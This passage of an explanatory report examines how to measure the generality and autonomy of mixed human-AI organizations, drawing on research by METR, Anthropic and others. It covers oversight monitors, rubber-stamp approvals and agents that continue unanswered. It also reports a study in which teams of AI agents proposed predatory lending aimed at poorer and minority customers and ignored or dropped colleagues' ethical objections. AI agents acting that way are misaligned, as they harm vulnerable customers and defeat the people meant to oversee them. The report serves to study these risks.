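A practical advantage of this measure is that organizations can apply it to a single system. Many psychological measures compare an individual with a population, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that it is hard to say what the relevant population would be for AI, for collectives, or for hybrids of the two. But the assessor needs a scale of difficulty, and the result depends on it. When the researchers rated the difficulty of sorting flowers into species in two ways, the correlation between capability and generality across 419 programs was −0.32 on one scale and 0.11 on the other.

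The choice is harder for a mixed organization, because work that is hard for people may be easy for software, and vice versa. Checking 5,000 invoices overnight would exhaust the clerk, but the messaging service might be unable to calm an angry farmer. A company could look narrow only because the assessor's scale suited its employees and not its software.

One solution is to measure generality on several scales. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates what each test question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Most ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. The paper then estimates the highest demand a model can usually meet on each scale. One small model had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 on three reasoning scales. It answered 90.5% of questions on a mathematics test whose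 typical demands on these scales were 2, 1 and 0, but 13.3% on a test with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. Across 15 language models, these ratings predicted success on unfamiliar tests better than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried.

Zhou and colleagues tested models, not organizations, though they say others could extend the scales to agents. An assessor could rate the demands of a few hundred freight jobs and find the levels at which the company starts to fail. Building the company's profile from the best member's ability on each scale would be a mistake. Suppose a job needs level 3 in both law and geography. One service has level 4 in law and level 1 in geography, and another has the reverse. Together they can do the job if its legal and geographical parts are separate, but they may both fail if the legal question depends on the truck's route.

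### Taking out the people or the software

Any of these measures can be used in a removal test, which measures how performance changes when one component or all the people are taken out. With the arithmetic mean, removing the people from the freight company lowers its score by 0.30, and removing the AI lowers it by 0.22. These losses add up to 0.52, well below the company's full score of 0.78. The gap arises because people and AI can partly replace each other, so without one, the other still reads most of the documents.

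Without people, the company loses nothing in the routine work of reading, routing and quoting, but loses 0.6 in each of the other three kinds of work, which involve exceptions. An assessor who reported only the average loss of 0.30 would also miss this difference.

How the assessor removes the clerk can change the result. If the software stops because it is waiting for the clerk to approve a payment, the test has measured the software's permissions rather than its abilities. The assessor should therefore repeat the test in a simulation that grants every approval automatically. If performance recovers, the company could end its dependence on the clerk by changing a setting.

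The score also depends on how long the test lasts. In the first week without software, the employees might struggle to find the paper forms. After three months, they might have hired help and improved on their score of 0.57. A short test shows what would happen in a sudden failure. Measuring how well the rest of the organization can adapt requires a longer one.

### Dividing the credit

Managers and regulators may still want to know how much of the company's 0.78 is due to people and how much to AI. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such totals. In his method, members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the improvement it brings. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

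With two members there are two orders. If the people join first, they bring 0.57, and the AI then adds 0.22. If the AI joins first, it brings 0.48, and the people add 0.30. The averages are

people: (0.57 + 0.30)/2 = 0.43

AI: (0.48 + 0.22)/2 = 0.35,

which sum to 0.78. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets a few reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the total, members who contribute equally must receive equal shares, a member who never adds anything must receive nothing, and the shares for two separate tasks must add up to the shares for both together.

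The division is still a convention, because it gives equal weight to every order of adding the components, and some orders may be more relevant than others. The freight company had employees before it had AI, so the relevant figure for an owner who wants to know what the software has added is 0.22. For a regulator concerned about what would happen if the staff left, it is 0.30. The Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.43 don't measure either of these effects. In document reading, people have a Shapley value of 0.3 even though removing them changes nothing, because they could do much of the work without the software.

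The result also depends on what counts as one member. Suppose a job succeeds only if the software and all three employees take part. If the employees count as one group, they and the software each get half the credit. If each employee counts separately, all four members get a quarter, so the employees' combined share rises to three-quarters. Counting separately also makes testing slower. The company's four services, routing program and three employees can form 255 different teams, and testing them all at a week per team would take almost five years.

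### Do groups have a general ability?

Psychologists have asked whether a group can have something like a general intelligence of its own. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, accounts for much of this pattern. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 699 people working in groups of two to five (*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, 2010). The groups solved puzzles, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. One factor, named *c*, explained about 43% of the variation in the first study, and *c* was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Groups scored higher if their members were better at reading emotions and if no one dominated the conversation.

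*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How the members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* (Woolley) reviews a decade of this research and suggests its methods could help evaluate AI.

Other researchers have reached very different conclusions. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Bates and Gupta reported three studies in which members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson reanalyzed the earlier data the same year and found little support for a general factor. The 2021 analysis answers part of this criticism with a much larger sample, but Woolley and one of her original co-authors also worked on it. Also in 2021, Rowe,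 Hattie and Hester reviewed the research, found that most studies were too small to detect the relationships being tested, and called for independent replication.

Even if *c* exists, it would be of limited use for assessing one freight company. It describes how results vary across many groups, so an assessor would need to give the same tests to dozens of comparable companies. A high score would then show that the company did better than most on those tests, but not how it would cope with a task unlike those tests.

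### Synergy among AI agents

Recent tests of AI groups compare them with their own members instead. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) sets three levels for a group to pass. The group must outperform a single agent, then a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation, and finally a set of separate agents that counts as correct if any one of them gets the right answer.

We can apply the last standard to the freight company by treating its people and its AI as two members. If their failures are unrelated, at least one of them would succeed at about 79% of jobs. The company succeeds at 78%, so it does no better than this standard overall. But it resolves 80% of customs disputes, compared with a standard of 68%, and 70% of damaged loads, compared with 64%. In those two kinds of work, people and AI can together complete jobs that neither could complete alone. The company falls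 slightly short of the standard in routine work because it sometimes fails to use a correct answer from one of them.

A large group can also fail to combine its members' contributions. *Superminds Test* (2026) put 2,158 questions to the AI agents on a platform called MoltBook. Their joint answers were right 0.14% of the time, while two leading models working alone scored 7.0% and 15.7%. The main reason was that 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Because the agents so rarely responded to each other, the result is weak evidence of how well they could reason together.

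A better model also doesn't guarantee a better group. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tested teams built from eight language models on 25 simulated wildfire tasks. Performance didn't rise steadily with model size. The choice of model mattered, but better team organization improved performance by a broadly similar proportion across models.

Other researchers look for synergy in the information that members carry. Suppose two offices each issue a random code of 0 or 1, and the port releases a container only if the codes match. Neither code alone indicates whether the container will be released, but the two together do, so all the information is synergistic. If both offices had copies of the same release notice, their information would be redundant, because either copy would be enough.

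Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures synergy of this kind in groups of AI agents. As *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains, the agents guessed numbers without seeing one another's guesses and learned only whether the group was too high or too low. Ordinary groups showed strong synergy over time but little useful coordination. Agents with distinct personas settled into different roles, and when they were also told to think about what the others might do, their roles began to complement each other. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when they had both.

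An assessor therefore can't treat synergy as a measure of ability. If the freight company's quoting service and route planner kept overreacting to each other, their joint behaviour could be impossible to predict from either one alone, but the company would still lose money. Synergy might be more useful as a warning that tests of separate components will miss something. To measure it, the assessor would need long records of what each member did, including what the dispatcher said on the phone.

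### Learning a job nobody planned for

All the tests so far use tasks that somebody chose in advance, so developers can prepare a system for them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher if it reaches a given level of skill on less familiar tasks, with less prior knowledge and less practice.

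This comes closer to Drexler's view that general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities. It also suggests a harder test for the freight company. The assessor prepares ten tasks in secret, such as moving medicines that must stay below eight degrees, or sending goods by river when a bridge closes. For each task, the company must set up a new service and then use it on 50 fresh jobs. The assessor records how many jobs succeed, how long the setup took, and how many hours people worked on it.

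Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say their measure could extend to learning if the difficulty of a task took into account how much help the system received, but they describe this as a research programme for years to come. An assessor can start more simply by counting the new tasks a company masters with different amounts of human work. Suppose the company takes the test in January, and again in December with ten different tasks of similar difficulty.

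| Human work allowed per task | Tasks mastered in January | Tasks mastered in December |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Up to 5 hours | 1 | 6 |
| Up to 40 hours | 5 | 9 |
| Up to 200 hours | 9 | 9 |

With 200 hours of help, the company is equally general in both months. With five hours, it has gone from one task to six.

The count should include hours worked by people outside the company, such as three engineers sent by the software's supplier to build the river service. The assessor also needs to know how long the employees would have taken without AI, because a task that they could master in four hours on their own is a weak test of the software.

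The test has weaknesses. A task is unfamiliar to the company only the first time, and it is hard to make two sets of ten tasks equally unfamiliar. The training data of the language model behind the services may also have included text about river freight, in which case Chollet would give the company less credit for its success. The source of the ability matters less for a risk assessment, because the company can use the river however its software learned to do so. But the assessor should be more careful about predicting success on tasks that no one has written about.

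Hours are also a crude unit. The manager could spend an hour explaining that the medicines must arrive cold and that late is better than warm. The dispatcher could spend an hour working out which barges have refrigerators, where they stop and whom to call. The table would count each as an hour of human work, although only the dispatcher would have supplied an ability that the software lacked.

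## How can the autonomy of a whole system be measured?

People can set goals for the freight company's software or supply abilities it lacks. To judge how far the software acts on its own, an assessor has to tell these contributions apart and find out which actions need permission. This means measuring four things separately: what the software could do alone, what the company permits it to do, what it does in practice, and who sets its goals.

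The answers can differ widely even for one component, such as the company's quoting service.

| What to measure | Result for the quoting service | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What it could do alone | It prices 80% of test jobs acceptably without people | Removal tests |
| What it is permitted to do | It may send quotes below €2,000 unasked, which covers 60% of jobs | Code, settings and contracts |
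| What it does in practice | 45% of quotes go out unseen, because the dispatcher likes to check those for regular customers | Logs and observation |
| Who sets its goals | The manager sets the profit margin for every quote | Interviews and experiments |

The company could truthfully describe this service as 80%, 60%, 45% or 0% autonomous. A better model would raise the 80% figure but might not change the others. The manager could raise the 60% figure in a minute by changing the limit.

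### The role left to the user

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and also mentions the levels that carmakers use for automated driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user.

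| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or an action needs approval |
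| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions, and the user can only monitor it |

To show that these levels don't depend on ability, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent with the same model, tools and request at every level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis. At level 3, the agent does the research and asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy.

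They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many powerful tools but keeps asking for feedback. An assessor who knows only an agent's autonomy level therefore doesn't know how much damage it could do.

The names of the levels can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale, which names the role of the person, with one by Morris and colleagues, which names the role of the AI. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a "consultant" (level 3) is a person who advises an AI, but on Morris and colleagues' scale, a "consultant" (level 2) is an AI that advises a person. A supplier that describes its software as "consultant level" could mean either.

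In a network of agents, the level of a single agent can understate the autonomy of the whole system. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, and this can be another AI. Suppose the freight company's route planner does nothing without the routing program's approval. The routing program is its user, so the route planner is close to level 1. But if no employee ever looks at the routes, the software as a whole plans them at level 5. An assessor grading the whole system should therefore consider only the roles of its people and ignore the approvals that one program gives another.

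Even then, a single level for the company would hide how much autonomy varies between kinds of work. The software might send routine messages at level 5, pay invoices at level 4 and help with strikes at level 1. Reporting a level for each kind of work would be more useful.

### What the code permits

Someone still has to determine a system's level of autonomy, and the supplier's description may be wrong. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, assess autonomy by reading the orchestration code, the software that passes messages between language models and their tools. This is cheaper than running the agents and avoids the risk that they cause harm during the test. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for teams of agents, and scored each of five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

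| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agents can only converse | They can run any code |
| Environment | They have limited internet access, memory and computing power | They can reach the internet and the machine they run on |
| Orchestration | They interact in a fixed order | Their interactions have no set end |
| Human involvement | They always consult the user | They never consult the user |
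| Observability | Users get dashboards or explanations | There are no logs |

Of the ten applications, eight could run arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user. GPT-Academic had the highest level of autonomy for its actions, environment and orchestration, but its agents always consulted the user. Averaging its scores would have made it look moderately autonomous, even though none of these four scores was moderate.

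Three researchers scored every application. Their overall Fleiss' kappa was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well about human involvement (0.65). They agreed poorly about actions (0.30) because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen. Ten applications are too few to show how well the method would work on others.

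Code that includes a human role can give a misleading picture of a system's autonomy. Cihon and colleagues note that one agent may talk to the user while running many others that never do. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after several failed searches. The answer may depend on which actions the agent takes before approval.

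At the freight company, the code would show that payments wait in a queue for the clerk, but not that the clerk approves the whole queue at five o'clock with one click. Some limits are also set outside the code. The bank might refuse transfers above €10,000 whatever the software requests, or the dispatcher might have given the software a password that lets it do far more than its developers intended.

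### What agents do in use

Observation can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message) from the programming interface through which thousands of customers use Anthropic's models. It also used data from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and the researchers did not read it themselves.

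About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and the freight company's messaging service sends such emails throughout the day.

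These averages mostly describe software development, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. The sampling also gives more weight to agents that act often, so an agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single payment. People had some part in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones, perhaps because checking every step becomes impractical when there are many.

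The 73% could be too high or too low. A check of Claude's classifications found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But people may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. If the freight company used Claude, Anthropic would receive one request to read an invoice and another to write a message. It would have no reliable way to tell that both concerned the same shipment, and it wouldn't see the clerk approve the payment in the company's own software. It also wouldn't see any services that used another developer's model.

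In Claude Code, the researchers measured the length of each turn, which is how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were giving the agent more freedom, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time with just as little supervision.

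### Why experienced users approve and interrupt more

New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

A shift in how people supervise could explain both changes. People who approve each action can correct a mistake before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while people who turn on automatic approval have to watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that require people to approve every action.

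The pattern could have other causes. Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so some people may take a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more correction. A rate of 9% doesn't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, whereas the freight company can't test a promise to a customer in the same way.

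The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask the user questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the user picks one of several plans the agent wrote, it is hard to say whether the user or the agent made the plan.

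Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) tries to measure how people and AI divide such decisions, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

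A typical prompt led Claude to take about ten actions, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Prompts from experts in the subject led to 12 actions, compared with five for novices. More autonomy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user understands less, and a knowledgeable dispatcher might be able to delegate more than a new one. However, the study left out sessions that ran without a user present, where an assessor would expect to find the most autonomy. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

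### Long tasks and long running times

Developers and journalists often describe autonomy in hours, but the hours can refer to different things. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task in a set takes a human expert. They run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

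We can write a curve of this kind as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1. The agent would then complete half of 27-hour tasks, but it would complete 80% only of tasks that take people 6.75 hours or less.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

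A 27-hour horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person. It doesn't mean that an agent can run unsupervised for 27 hours. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 27-hour task in five hours. Conversely, a script that checks an inbox every minute could run alone for a year without doing anything that would take a person more than a few seconds. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

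Anthropic's February study shows how different the two kinds of hours can be. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The figures aren't directly comparable, but we couldn't have estimated one from the other.

OpenAI has published a third kind of figure, which adds up the running time of many agents. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays converts total running time into eight-hour days, so it represents about 25 hours. That could be one agent running for about a day or 25 agents running for an hour each. The figure also doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did.

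The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative tried, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

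METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. They are mainly about software, come with clear instructions and don't depend on knowing colleagues or past conversations. Models do worse where success requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A time horizon is therefore evidence of what one agent could do alone on well-specified work. An assessor can't use it to tell what the freight company's software could do about a strike, or what the company lets the software do.

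### AI companies as test cases

Companies that develop AI are probably the best-measured human-AI systems. Their agents leave detailed records, their work is mostly digital, and outsiders want to know how much of AI research is now done by AI.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its computing power. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the research index works. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded each kind from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works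 without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of that work, but did none of it fully autonomously. This rise in the share Claude led may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because many tasks could have been just below the line between collaborating and leading. Having people grade a sample of the tasks would also be useful, since one company's model did both the work and the grading.

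In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success rates ranged from 79% for checking on training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

An average like this depends on what people choose to delegate. If half the tasks were checks on training runs and half were the harder kind of coding, the agents would complete 52%. If researchers instead delegated four checks for every coding task, the agents would complete 68% without having improved. The average could also fall as agents improved, if researchers began to trust them with harder work.

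Google DeepMind found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote a higher share of Anthropic's code. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported a share of 80%, and Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reported more than 90%, based on the company's securities filing.

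| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led | About 26% |
| Anthropic | Measured research and development work that Claude did fully autonomously | None |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents that they completed unaided | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |

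We can't rank the companies with these figures, because all of them could be true of a single company. For example, a research team might have 50 tasks in a month and give 20 to agents, which complete 10 without help. The agents have then completed 50% of the tasks they were given but only 20% of the team's tasks. If they also write code for the other 40 tasks while people tell them what to write, AI could have written 90% of the team's code.

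A large share of AI-written code also doesn't mean that people get ten times as much done. One guess, in a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was that engineers would become less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of the code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Spending is an even poorer guide to autonomy. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents by mid-August. OpenAI's figure for November was $2,400. These amounts don't show how autonomous the agents were, because an agent that fails repeatedly can cost more than one that succeeds on the first try.

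Progress can also speed up without autonomous AI. METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a simple extrapolation would put full automation of AI research less than a year away.

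Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Few organizations will ever give an assessor as much access as METR had.

These percentages don't show who sets the goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September with the same title, says people still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These may be a few dozen decisions among millions, so they would barely affect a count of tasks.

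### Counting decisions or weighing them

The freight company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a week, with €500,000 at stake in total. The software makes 950 of them, mostly small quotes and routine bookings, and these carry €100,000. People make the other 50, which carry €400,000. The software's autonomy is

by count: 950/1,000 = 95%

by value: €100,000/€500,000 = 20%.

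The software makes 95% of the decisions but accounts for 20% of their total value, because its average decision is worth about €105 and a person's is worth €8,000. Both percentages are correct. The owners can use the 95% to see how much routine work people no longer do, but the 20% is closer to what an insurer wants to know.

Suppose the manager now lets the software make ten more decisions a week, all of them on contracts worth €25,000 each. The software's autonomy rises only from 95% to 96% when measured by count, but from 20% to 70% when measured by value.

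A count of decisions is also easy to change without changing the business. If the software's records list each stop on a route as a separate decision, the company might record 5,000 decisions a week, with people making 1% of them. Measuring by value avoids this, because splitting a €100 booking into five parts leaves the total at €100.

However, a decision can also cause harm that isn't financial. A message that reveals a customer's address might involve no money and still put someone in danger. Valuing each decision separately can also hide an error that many decisions share. If the software misreads one bank's account numbers, hundreds of small payments could go wrong in a night. An assessor could therefore group decisions that would fail together, and separately measure the share of irreversible actions that the software takes alone.

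The manager's quarterly target is harder to count because it is one decision that influences all the others. If we gave it the value of everything it affects, people would seem to control the whole €500,000, even if the manager paid little attention to the target. It is better to leave targets out of both percentages and report separately who sets them.

### When approval is a formality

The calculation assumes that we know who made each decision. Suppose that in 30 of the 50 human decisions, the clerk approved payments that the software proposed, worth €300,000 in total. These are human decisions if the clerk reads each proposal and sometimes refuses, but if the clerk approves everything, it would be more accurate to attribute them to the software. Its autonomy would then be 98% by count and 80% by value, even though its code and permissions would be the same. Feng and colleagues recognize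 the risk of meaningless approvals at level 4, where the user mostly approves actions.

An approval is real only if the clerk has time to check, enough information to notice a problem and the power to refuse. A clerk with 300 approvals in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds for each. That might be enough to compare two account numbers but not to telephone a supplier. The assessor should also find out what happens when nobody answers. In AutoGen, an agent set to consult a person after every step may still continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply, so a request that nobody answers at night would count as approved.

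The approval rate alone can't show whether a clerk is really checking payments, because a clerk who approves 99.9% of them may be careless or the software may be very good. The assessor could add 20 false invoices to the queue over a month, with the owners' consent and a block on paying them. If the clerk rejects 18 of them and only 1% of the genuine invoices, the approval is a real check. If the clerk rejects two of them, or 10%, and also 10% of the genuine invoices, the clerk is doing no better than chance. This tests only the clerk's check, and the software alone might still be more accurate than the two together, as in some of the experiments on people working with AI.

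The same test would work for people who monitor agents instead of approving each action. IT之家 reports that an automated system at Anthropic examines agents' actions before they happen, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 with the highest priority, or one in 2,000. Whether those 50 reviews are enough depends on how well the software ranks the transcripts. An evaluator could plant harmful transcripts among the ordinary ones and count how many reach a person.

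Real checking also takes time. The Next Web reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. This is some evidence that people were still reading the code, but it also gives the company a reason to have them read less of it. If approvals at the freight company have become much faster, an assessor should ask whether the clerk got better tools or stopped checking.

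Targets need a different test, because a company has only four a year. Before the software proposes the next one, the assessor could ask the manager to write down a target and the reasons for it. The software would then propose a target that the assessor had deliberately set so high that drivers would have to skip their rest breaks to meet it. A manager who still sets the company's goals should notice the problem and be able to suggest a better target.

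## If every component is safe, is the whole system safe?

Suppose the manager approves the new target without noticing that it leaves drivers no time to rest. The quoting service promises earlier deliveries, the route planner adds stops to each trip, and the messaging service confirms the times with customers. Each service may have passed its own safety test, but the drivers still lose their breaks.

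*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. Lack of internet access is compositional in the freight company's software, because if none of the four services can connect to the internet, the four together can't either. A spending limit is not compositional, because four services that can each spend €10,000 a day can spend €40,000 between them. We have to look at experiments to find out whether good behaviour is compositional.

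### Teams of consultants and coders

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. Team members had different roles, communicated with one another and worked towards a common goal.

In ten consultancy scenarios, a client asks for a business proposal. The scenarios are based on conduct that US federal agencies acted against, such as discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern email one another, and a communications director writes the proposal. For comparison, a single agent receives the list of roles and imagines the discussion before writing its own proposal. AI models grade each proposal from 1 to 7, separately for business value and ethics. The ethics score measures how well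 the proposal follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave.

In the two software tasks, a project manager divides the work among coding agents, who approve one another's code. One task is to recommend 50 news articles that attract many views but contain little misinformation, using data in which false articles tend to get more views. The other is to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while limiting costs and missed cases. The researchers run the finished programs on new data, so these tasks don't need an AI grader.

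With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher on average for business and lower for ethics than single agents did. In the consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on the seven-point scale. The gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, so refusals alone don't explain it, even though single agents refused more often and refusals got nearly full marks for ethics.

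In one scenario, a bank wants to increase its profits from lending and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of minorities who refinance their loans or pay late fees. The single agent declined to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances. The organization of agents proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, offering them automatic refinancing and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. According to Shen and colleagues, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, while the organization scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

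The business scores are weak evidence that the organizations were more capable. The grading instructions reward aggressive timelines and penalize proposals that replace the client's problem with a more ethical one, so an agent willing to do what the client wants would outscore an equally skilled agent that isn't. The researchers also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often a company's agents would face that conflict in ordinary work.

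To check the AI graders, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On an ethics scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the AI graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. People also rated the organizations' proposals as less ethical, but by a somewhat smaller margin, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the AI graders' (0.57). The raters weren't ethics specialists, and each proposal had only one rater, so we can't tell how closely people would have agreed with one another.

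### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read transcripts to find out why the organizations behaved differently. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as making financial projections, usually completed them without raising any. When a manager divided the work, agents tended not to apply constraints that were missing from their instructions. At the freight company, the route planner might fit fourteen stops into a day because nobody had told it about rest breaks.

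Objections also had little effect. Some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. Others went along with a harmful plan, adding caveats or compliance paperwork to it. An agent working alone can end the work by refusing, but if one of twelve agents refuses, the other eleven can still produce a proposal.

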